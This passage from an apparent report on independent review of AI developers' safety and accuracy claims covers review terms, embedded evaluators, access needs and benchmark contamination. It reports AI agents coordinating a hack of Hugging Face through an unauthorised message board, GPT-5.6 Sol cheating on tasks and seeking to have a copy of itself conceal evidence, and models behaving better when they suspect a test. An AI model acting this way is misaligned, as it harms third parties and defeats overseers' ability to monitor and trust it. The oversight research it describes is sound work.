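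The agreement should also cover what happens if the developer changes the claim during the review. Anthropic planned changes to part of its February 2026 risk report after METR had reviewed it. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how the two differed, and said it would publish another if the final wording affected its opinions. A developer should be free to correct a mistake a reviewer finds, but readers should be able to see that the mistake was there.

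Developers want to know that reviewers will keep their secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

### Vetoes, redactions and the right to mention them

A publication veto, which lets the developer stop a review from coming out, is a more serious restriction than redaction, which lets it remove confidential material. The veto matters even if the developer never uses it, because a reviewer who knows that the developer can block the report has a reason to write one that the developer will accept.

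METR has worked under several versions of these terms. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it cautioned against treating its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit. It did that work under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to share its findings outside the companies.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in early 2026, it could publish its reviews, but Anthropic had a general veto. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) gives readers some help in judging the result. It has a section on redaction decisions, and METR tried to mark where non-public evidence influenced a conclusion.

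The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, removed the companies' veto over the final publication. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After each company approved which non-public information about itself could be disclosed, METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

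But METR also gave each company a "silent exit". Until a company approved the release of any of its information, it could leave the project without METR telling anyone. If a fifth company had joined, read an alarming private report about itself and left, the public report would still have covered four companies, and readers would not have known about the fifth. There is no sign that this happened, but the terms make it impossible to tell. Readers face the same problem when a company tests 27 versions of a model and publishes the score of only one.

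METR acknowledges that it accepted the silent exit, and chose which redactions to resist, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Any careful reviewer would leave out weak claims, but avoiding comparisons is a bigger concession because a government or a large customer may most want to know which company is worst.

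METR's terms have not improved steadily. A month after the four-company report, METR again needed a company's approval to publish a review, this time of GPT-5.6 Sol. Under its October 2026 policy, METR has the right to disclose that redactions occurred.

That right does little harm to an honest developer, because its secrets stay protected while readers learn that they are not seeing all of the evidence. How much they learn depends on the wording. The Frontier Risk Report opens by stating that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR decided what counted as important, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. A stricter rule would require the reviewer to mark every redaction and give the general reason for it, such as security or trade secrets.

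OpenAI's newer agreements contain restrictions that are easy to overlook. Transluce controls its own report and can say publicly if redactions affected its conclusions. But it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which in effect gives OpenAI a veto over those results. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

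Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI if Apollo misunderstands an informal remark. It also means that an employee's warning may never reach the public, although Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI is not allowed to ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

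### An investigation on restricted terms

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

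The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. That is a fair question, but its answer could shift some of the blame from the model to the test. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation would cover. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. It also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced the behaviour.

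The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved. They spoke to nine of the company's researchers in some depth.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of a break-in. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Some were duplicates of the earlier ones, so the total was about 1,300. To see whether many were still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in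 their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Any reviewer who has to work with data selected by the developer can use a check like this if there is a second set of records to compare the data with.

The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, especially since many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which they spot-checked but often had to rely on. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and its analysis tended to reflect the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, running about 5% of the agents involved, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Using another company's model as well would have let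 them compare the two analyses, but OpenAI would have had to share its transcripts outside the company or allow a competitor's model onto its own systems.

OpenAI didn't pay the investigators, but gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate. OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The report notes where a redaction removed something important, such as some context about how the main model was trained and used, which OpenAI took out to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. These changes may matter more than the redactions, because readers can't see where the investigators made them.

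The argument against these terms is that OpenAI had too much control over the result. It set the dates, helped set the questions, supplied the evidence and decided which non-public facts could appear. The public probably also wanted to know why OpenAI's safeguards failed, but the agreement excluded that question.

Wijk and colleagues think it is very valuable to bring in independent researchers early, while the company is still working out what happened. OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts and raised its usual limits so that they could analyse the data quickly. They call the exercise an excellent precedent for outside investigations.

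The reviewers were right to accept OpenAI's terms. If they had refused, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's account, and they published enough about the terms for readers to discount the findings where necessary. They also avoided endorsing OpenAI's report on the incident, which they did not see before it came out. But their report cannot support a claim that OpenAI's safeguards are now adequate, and the review could set a bad precedent if other companies treat these terms as the most they need to offer.

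### Employee-like access

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer's offices, with access comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement. Outsiders have usually tested the finished model shortly before its release, and such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is correct.

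On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company computers and a place to work. Their access to internal tools and systems is almost the same as that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. When it announced the Accenture deal, Anthropic said that such access lets evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to employees. They may therefore learn about problems they would not have known to ask about in a written request.

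Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same EconoTimes article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautions that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

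Anthropic named two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. SecureBio developed the virology test discussed earlier, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic was also in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that his company would offer employee-level access too, but its pilot does not. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman described.

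### Is METR independent enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, government officials who sometimes work inside a bank alongside its employees. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, attacks the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, too small to watch the company and easy for the company to remove.

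METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

Reviewers' funding is also a concern. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. According to Gyges, Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

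METR's policy addresses some conflicts of interest. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. It commits to reducing other conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments. Its rule on direct payment is stricter than that of accounting firms, which take fees from the companies they audit. But the ban on employee donations doesn't stop money from a company's investors from reaching METR through a foundation. Disclosing a friendship also doesn't remove the conflict, and readers can't judge how much it affected a report.

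Another gap in the policy is free use of the companies' models. METR says that it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. The $400,000 that OpenAI provided for the incident investigation was spent on the investigation itself, so it was more a working resource than a fee. But METR would miss the free tokens for its general research if a company withdrew them after a harsh report. METR could estimate and publish the value of what it gets from each company.

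Gyges exaggerates how small METR is by doubting that it has enough relevant staff for a game of poker. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, and it has six people at Anthropic. The underlying point still stands, since six people cannot follow everything that a company with thousands of employees does. They can investigate a few important claims well, provided that they choose which ones. METR would be a weak watchdog for the whole company, but its size is no reason to dismiss a report on a particular claim.

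Gyges considers Anthropic's ability to remove METR the least important of these objections, but it is the most damaging to Amodei's comparison. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes their findings, and the supervisors can order it to change what it is doing. METR can only publish, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. The comparison is accurate about where the evaluators sit and what they can see, but misleading about their power. METR has some protection because news of its removal would embarrass Anthropic. That protection would be stronger if the agreement ran for a fixed period and let METR publish its reasons for leaving.

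Only a law can give a reviewer access that the developer cannot take away. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed draft European Union rules that would let the European Commission inspect a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers that run it. The Commission could also demand the same levels of access that the developer gives its own employees. METR, which Anthropic now admits by invitation, already has a contract to advise the Commission's AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Some of its expertise may eventually help officials who can inspect models without a developer's invitation.

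## Getting access to the model, the test data and the records

Even with a good agreement, the reviewer still has to decide what to ask for, depending on the claim. The model's answers and the scoring rules may be enough to check an accuracy score, but they would reveal little about whether the model hides things from its developer.

### What to ask for

| Item | What a reviewer can check with it |
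|---|---|
| The model's answers | Accuracy and failure rates on the reviewer's own questions |
| Output probabilities (the model's numerical scores for the words it might write next) | Whether the model is less confident when it is wrong |
| Written reasoning | Whether the model suspected a test, or knew it was breaking a rule |
| Internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer) | Signs of suspicion or deception that the model doesn't write down |
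| A version with fewer safeguards, and permission to retrain it | What the model could do if someone got round its safeguards |
| Test questions and transcripts | Scoring mistakes, cheating and missing tasks |
| Training-data records | Whether the model had already seen the test questions |
| Incident logs | How the model has misbehaved in real use, and whether anyone noticed |
| Staff interviews | Which tests the company ran but didn't report |

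Reading a test's transcripts can change its result completely, because they can show cheating that a list of passes and failures would not. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

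Written reasoning matters because some models recognise when they are being tested and behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages where o3 speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary customers could not have run this experiment because they can't edit a model's reasoning.

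Reviewers may need access to a model's activations because its written output doesn't always show when it suspects a test. Anthropic found signs of such suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview's activations, but not in its writing, at a rate of 6.5%, while written signs appeared at a rate of 0.8%. Apollo proposes that if a developer's own testers used a certain kind of access, external reviewers should get the equivalent unless the developer can show that the reviewers don't need it. The rule is sensible because a developer that has already built the tools would struggle to argue that the request is impractical.

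Training-data records show whether a model could have answered test questions from memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of leaked questions for roughly half of the 31 models they examined. If the developer won't open its records, a reviewer can use a held-out test set, whose questions the developer has never seen.

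Incident logs are harder to replace. OpenAI told METR about cases inside the company where GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, including attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR found this partly reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the behaviour and the company had reported it. But if a later model appears to misbehave less often, it may have learned to evade the monitors. METR says tests of a finished model before its release can't show whether it has, because a reviewer would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

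### Three simulated audits

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) compares how much an audit improves with more access, more queries or more computing power. The auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to make one kind of judgement about another model. The researchers used the probe's size as a proxy for computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answers. The researchers then added output scores or probabilities, followed by the activations of the model's hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input.

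For a fairness audit, they trained 1,650 small classifiers, which are models that sort cases into two categories. The probe had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap is 0.15. The probe saw between 4 and 100 answers at a time.

Seeing inside the classifiers barely helped to measure the gap in approval rates between groups, because the gap depends only on the classifiers' answers, and collecting more answers makes the estimate more accurate. With approval rates near 50%, a reviewer who only counted approvals would need about 4,800 answers for each group to measure the gap to within two percentage points. To check a fairness claim, it is usually better to ask for a larger query allowance than for the weights.

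The next audit simulated a dishonest developer. The researchers trained another 1,500 classifiers and replaced some of their answers with answers to different inputs. For each replacement, they chose a similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence, so the switch would be hard to spot. The probe had to distinguish the honest answers from the manipulated ones. The researchers scored it by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

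With only the model's answers, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or number of queries. Output scores added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these raised the average to about 0.69. Access mattered much more than probe size or the number of queries, but an auditor with that score would still make many mistakes.

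For lie detection, the researchers used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama and Mistral. Each transcript contained a true-or-false question and the model's reply. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right.

Nearly all the benefit of access came from the hidden layer nearest the output. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90 on average, slightly less than the 0.92 it reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. For Mistral, however, deeper layers kept helping, and extra transcripts could make up for missing access.

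| Audit and measure | More queries or transcripts | Larger probe | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (average error) | 0.04 to 0.10 lower, with larger probes | 0.02 to 0.10 lower | 0.01 to 0.03 lower |
| Manipulated answers (AUROC) | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps | About 0.19 higher in total |
| Lies (AUROC) | 0.17 higher without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 higher, with 3,000 transcripts | 0.13 higher from the layer nearest the output, at most 0.01 from each further layer |

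A reviewer can use these results to negotiate. If a developer refuses access to activations, the reviewer can ask for more queries instead, provided that queries can replace activations for the task. Queries can nearly replace them for detecting lies, but not for detecting manipulated answers.

The figures may not carry over to a real audit. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation audits had only five inputs, and the language models had been told to lie. Training the probes also required knowing the right answers, which the researchers did and a real auditor often wouldn't. The researchers describe their results as a lower bound, since a better method might achieve more with the same resources. But their charts of how the resources trade off show the best of 64 runs on the test data. An auditor can't know in advance which run will do best, so the charts probably overstate how well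 this method works.

### The auditing game

Goyal and colleagues did not test access to training data, which may matter more than access to activations for some claims. In a 2025 auditing game run by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, participants examined a model with a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, participants with the weights and training data uncovered the objective, but a team with only ordinary access did not.

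The game is closer to reviewing a risk report than the classifiers are, because participants had to find a problem without knowing what it was. But it was one exercise with one model, and the successful participants had both the weights and the training data, so the result alone can't show whether the weights or the data made the difference. Goyal and colleagues also cite a comparison in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that didn't.

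### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies. More confidence requires more access.

At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor must have more access to non-public information and rely less on what the company says. AAL-2 also covers risks across the company, which matters because, as Apollo Research points out, many risks depend as much on a company's monitors and procedures as on the model.

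At AAL-3 the auditor makes fewer assumptions than at lower levels, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company. Depending on the level and scope of the audit, auditors might need model internals, training details, governance records, staff interviews and records of how the company uses its computing power. Computing records are useful because a large undisclosed training run would be hard to hide in them.

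Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. In the manipulation experiment, the average probe was far from able to rule out deception even with access to every layer of a tiny classifier, which suggests why AAL-4 is so ambitious.

### Why developers refuse

Developers' reasons for refusing access include trade secrets, privacy, copying and security. A model's weights cost a great deal to develop, and a thief could use them without the developer's safeguards. Training data and users' conversations contain personal information. Competitors can also use a model's answers to train cheaper models.

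These are good reasons to withhold the weights, because a developer can't recall a leaked copy, but weaker reasons to refuse a few vetted reviewers better access to answers and output probabilities. Goyal and colleagues note that people have already used ordinary customer access to extract training data, work out details of a model's design and get round its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms.

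A reviewer can often ask for less than full access. To check OpenAI's 4.8% error rate for ChatGPT, a reviewer could use a random sample of about 1,800 responses from separate conversations, with names removed, and wouldn't need the weights or every conversation. If the reviewer could grade the responses accurately, the sample would be large enough to measure the rate to within about one percentage point.

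The reviewer could read that sample in a secure room at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest an AI model could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. That is riskier, since the Hugging Face investigators took some time to notice mistakes in a model's analysis even though they had the original transcripts.

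### Keeping both the model and the questions secret

If the reviewer sends held-out test questions to the developer's servers, the developer could keep them and later train on them, even by accident. If the developer instead sends the model to the reviewer, it could lose control of the weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google tried to avoid both risks.

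Google's method uses a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory so that even its operator can't read it. A test takes five main steps:

1. The developer and the reviewer agree on the software that the enclave will run.
2. The enclave produces a digital fingerprint of its software, signed with a key built into the chip. Each side checks the fingerprint against the one it expects.
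3. The developer uploads the model and the reviewer uploads the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side inspects and approves the other's code. Either can hide parts of its code if the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on reserve questions from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own test with private questions about harmful content. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software that coordinated the tests. According to its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't see either institute's questions or the model's responses, and neither institute could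 see the weights. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had used the same software with only the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a science dataset, both public.

Trask and colleagues, who include staff of Google, AVERI and OpenMined, acknowledge gaps in what outsiders could verify. Some of Google's code was proprietary and would have taken too much work to remove, so AVERI accepted code that nobody outside Google could fully inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every part of the system software to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own service signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

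That last gap matters because an enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude against them. Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, so the pilot protected well against accidental leaks but less well against a determined developer. A reviewer could reduce the risk by using a cloud provider with no stake in the result.

The pilot is evidence that the method can work, but the technical report gives no test scores, so the pilot isn't evidence that Gemini is safe. The pilot also used a small model on a single graphics processor. Trask and colleagues have yet to extend the method to the largest models, which need many processors. They estimate that the encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work. Legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the encryption.

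A reviewer would also want to know that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. The reviewer could put some non-secret questions to both and compare the answers, although a developer could make small changes that this comparison misses.

### Written answers in place of access

A reviewer who can't inspect something can ask the developer for a written statement about it. METR did this in 2025 when it tested GPT-5 before release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning. This review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

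Written answers take little effort to get, and they make it harder for a company to claim later that nobody asked. An employee may also hesitate to put a false statement in writing. But a company can only report problems it knows about, and an honest employee may not know what another team did.

The public also can't judge how much OpenAI's answers were worth. Lucas Sato, replying for METR on the forum LessWrong, said that METR had redacted details of the checklist and some of its wording from the public report, but that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions. Publishing at least the questions would let readers see what METR had asked and what it had missed. A reviewer should also state which conclusions would change if an answer proved false.

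### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to get useful results from the access that companies have promised to outside evaluators. Access lets a reviewer collect evidence, but a poor method can still produce a wrong answer.

With full access and 3,000 transcripts, Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors scored an average of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. A reviewer who tested only the familiar kind would have reported that the detectors were almost perfect. When the lie consisted of changing an answer under pressure, the detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More transcripts often made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too. The researchers suggest that the probes had learned details specific to the lies in their training data.

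Cotra raises a similar problem with developers' tests of whether models have harmful goals. A model may score well because it learned in training to do well on those tests. This is hard to tell apart from a real improvement, and seeing more good scores doesn't help.

Reviewers can test their methods on models with planted faults, as in the auditing game. Someone else should plant the faults, without telling the reviewers what they are or which models have them. Reviewers who look inside a model and report no deception should also report how often the same method found planted deception.

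## Repeating accuracy tests on new data

To check an accuracy score, a reviewer should first try to get the same score using the developer's questions, model version and other test conditions. This step, called reproduction, shows whether the developer ran and reported the test correctly. It doesn't show whether the score would hold for other questions or users. To find that out, the reviewer changes one condition, repeats the test, then restores that condition and changes another.

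Suppose a developer reports that its model answers 90% of a set of medical questions correctly. The reviewer's results might look like this:

| Test | Score | Possible reasons for a drop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's questions and settings | 89% | Chance |
| New questions of the same kind | 82% | The model had seen some of the old questions, or the new ones are harder |
| Questions about another hospital's patients | 80% | The model does worse on these patients or their records |
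| The settings an ordinary customer gets | 76% | Extra computing or better tools raised the developer's score |

If the reviewer had changed all three conditions at once and got 65%, nobody could tell how much each change had affected the result. A final run with all the changes together is still useful, because customers face them all at once and their effects may not add up.

When a reviewer can't reproduce the developer's published result, the reviewer may have made a mistake. Comparing transcripts from the two runs for a few questions where the answers differ will often reveal a wrong setting. Some reproductions come very close to the developer's result, as CAIS's did when it ran GPT-5.4-nano in OpenAI's own coding tool.

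### OpenAI's 25% on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, when no other model had solved more than 2%. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said o3 had achieved this in internal tests with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it used a lot of computing power on each problem. Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, tested the released version of o3 the following April and found that it solved about 10%.

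Several conditions changed between the two tests. OpenAI used 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290 from an updated version of the problem set, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprinted TechCrunch report. OpenAI's set-up probably also used more computing power. The models differed too. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* notes that the December figure came from a prerelease version. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that OpenAI said it had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use.

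The change of questions can't explain the whole gap if the later set included all 180 problems. Solving 25% of those means solving 45, so even if o3 had failed all the other 110, it would have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. The rest of the gap must come from the computing power, the software around the model, the model itself or chance. Nobody outside OpenAI could separate these causes, because they didn't have the December model or its settings.

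OpenAI had also published a lower score in December, and Epoch AI's result matched it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote on LessWrong that the announcement contained two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch AI didn't know how OpenAI had produced the higher one, which might have involved extreme amounts of computing or taking the most common of many answers. The lower score is therefore true and supported, but the higher one could not be checked. OpenAI's mistake was to promote the higher score, which its customers could not get.

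Models have since improved, reaching 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd. The test has also changed. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, as it explains on the page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The corrections account for little of the improvement. Even if no model could have scored on the flawed problems, a model with 10% on the old version would have solved only about 17% of the sound ones. But the corrections are large enough that a reviewer comparing two models should run both on the same version.

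### Leaked questions

A model that saw a test's questions and answers in training can recall the answers without being able to solve the problems. If it can solve 60% of the questions without recall and has memorised the answers to 25% of them, it will score 25% plus 60% of the remaining 75%, or 70%. A developer can also inflate a score without training on the questions, by repeatedly adjusting the model and keeping the changes that raise its score on that test.

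People objected when they learned that OpenAI owned FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI paid for the benchmark and owns the 300 problems it commissioned. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly and did so only around the time of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train on the material. One reader rightly replied that Epoch AI should get the agreement in writing.

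None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. To look for signs that it did, Epoch AI has compared OpenAI's scores on problems whose solutions the company has with its scores on held-out problems. The results below come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| Model and problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Solutions held out |
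|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If OpenAI's models had memorised solutions, they should have done better on the problems in the first column of scores. On Tier 4 they did worse, and Epoch AI found no evidence of over-fitting by GPT-5.2 Pro. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did ten points better on the problems with known solutions, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems, the difference has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the check could have missed a substantial advantage.

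The comparison also assumes that the two groups of problems are equally hard. The Tier 4 results suggest that the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide some memorisation. A reviewer could test this by running another company's model, which should have seen neither group. If that model shows the same gap, a difference in difficulty is probably the cause. It is better still to have the same people write all the questions and then hold out a random selection.

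Held-out questions are also less secure if the developer has their text. OpenAI has all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to all but 53. A company with the questions could hire mathematicians to solve them, or have a strong model do it. The 20 held-out Tier 4 problems are better protected because OpenAI has neither the problems nor the solutions.

Held-out questions can still have published answers. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. The result supports a claim that the model can find solutions with the tools it has, but it is weaker evidence that the model could have worked out the mathematics itself.

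Using recent questions is another way to limit leaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another version using flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so the 61-point drop may not be due to leaks alone. But the 39% is more useful to a customer who wants to know how the model handles unfamiliar flaws.

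### Legal research tools

Developers sometimes make claims without giving a reproducible test. In 2023, companies selling AI tools to lawyers advertised that they had dealt with hallucinations, the false statements and invented cases that chatbots sometimes produce. Casetext wrote of "eliminating" them, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Their tools search a legal database, then have a model write an answer based on the results.

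Magesh and Surani (2024) tested such tools on just over 200 legal questions for *Hallucination-Free?*, which the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published in 2025. They preregistered the test, recording their plan before seeing the results so that they couldn't quietly change it to get a more striking figure. They included a false premise in some questions to see whether the tool would correct it. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law or the facts wrong, or cited a source that didn't support what it said.

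The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. LexisNexis' Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI were near the bottom of that range, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research was at the top. All three did better than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, so searching a legal database seems to help.

Thomson Reuters refused the researchers' requests for access to its Westlaw tool, so the first version of the study tested only one of the company's products, Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters then objected that this was the wrong product, because Practical Law mainly offers practical guidance and many of the questions were about case law. The objection was reasonable, but the company had caused the problem by refusing access. It then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

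One confirmed error refutes a claim of zero errors, but a reviewer has to check which kind of error the company ruled out. LexisNexis promised hallucination-free citations, which could mean just that every case its tool cites exists. An answer can cite a real case and still misstate what the court decided. The 17% rate contradicts the impression a busy lawyer would get from the advertisement, but it does not by itself show that Lexis+ AI invented cases.

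It is harder to say how often a typical customer would have seen an error, because the researchers chose their questions partly to expose weaknesses, and a lawyer's daily searches may be easier. As with ChatGPT's error rate, only the vendors have the data to measure the rate in everyday use. The results also describe the 2024 versions of the tools, so they don't show how well the current ones work.

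### The Epic sepsis model

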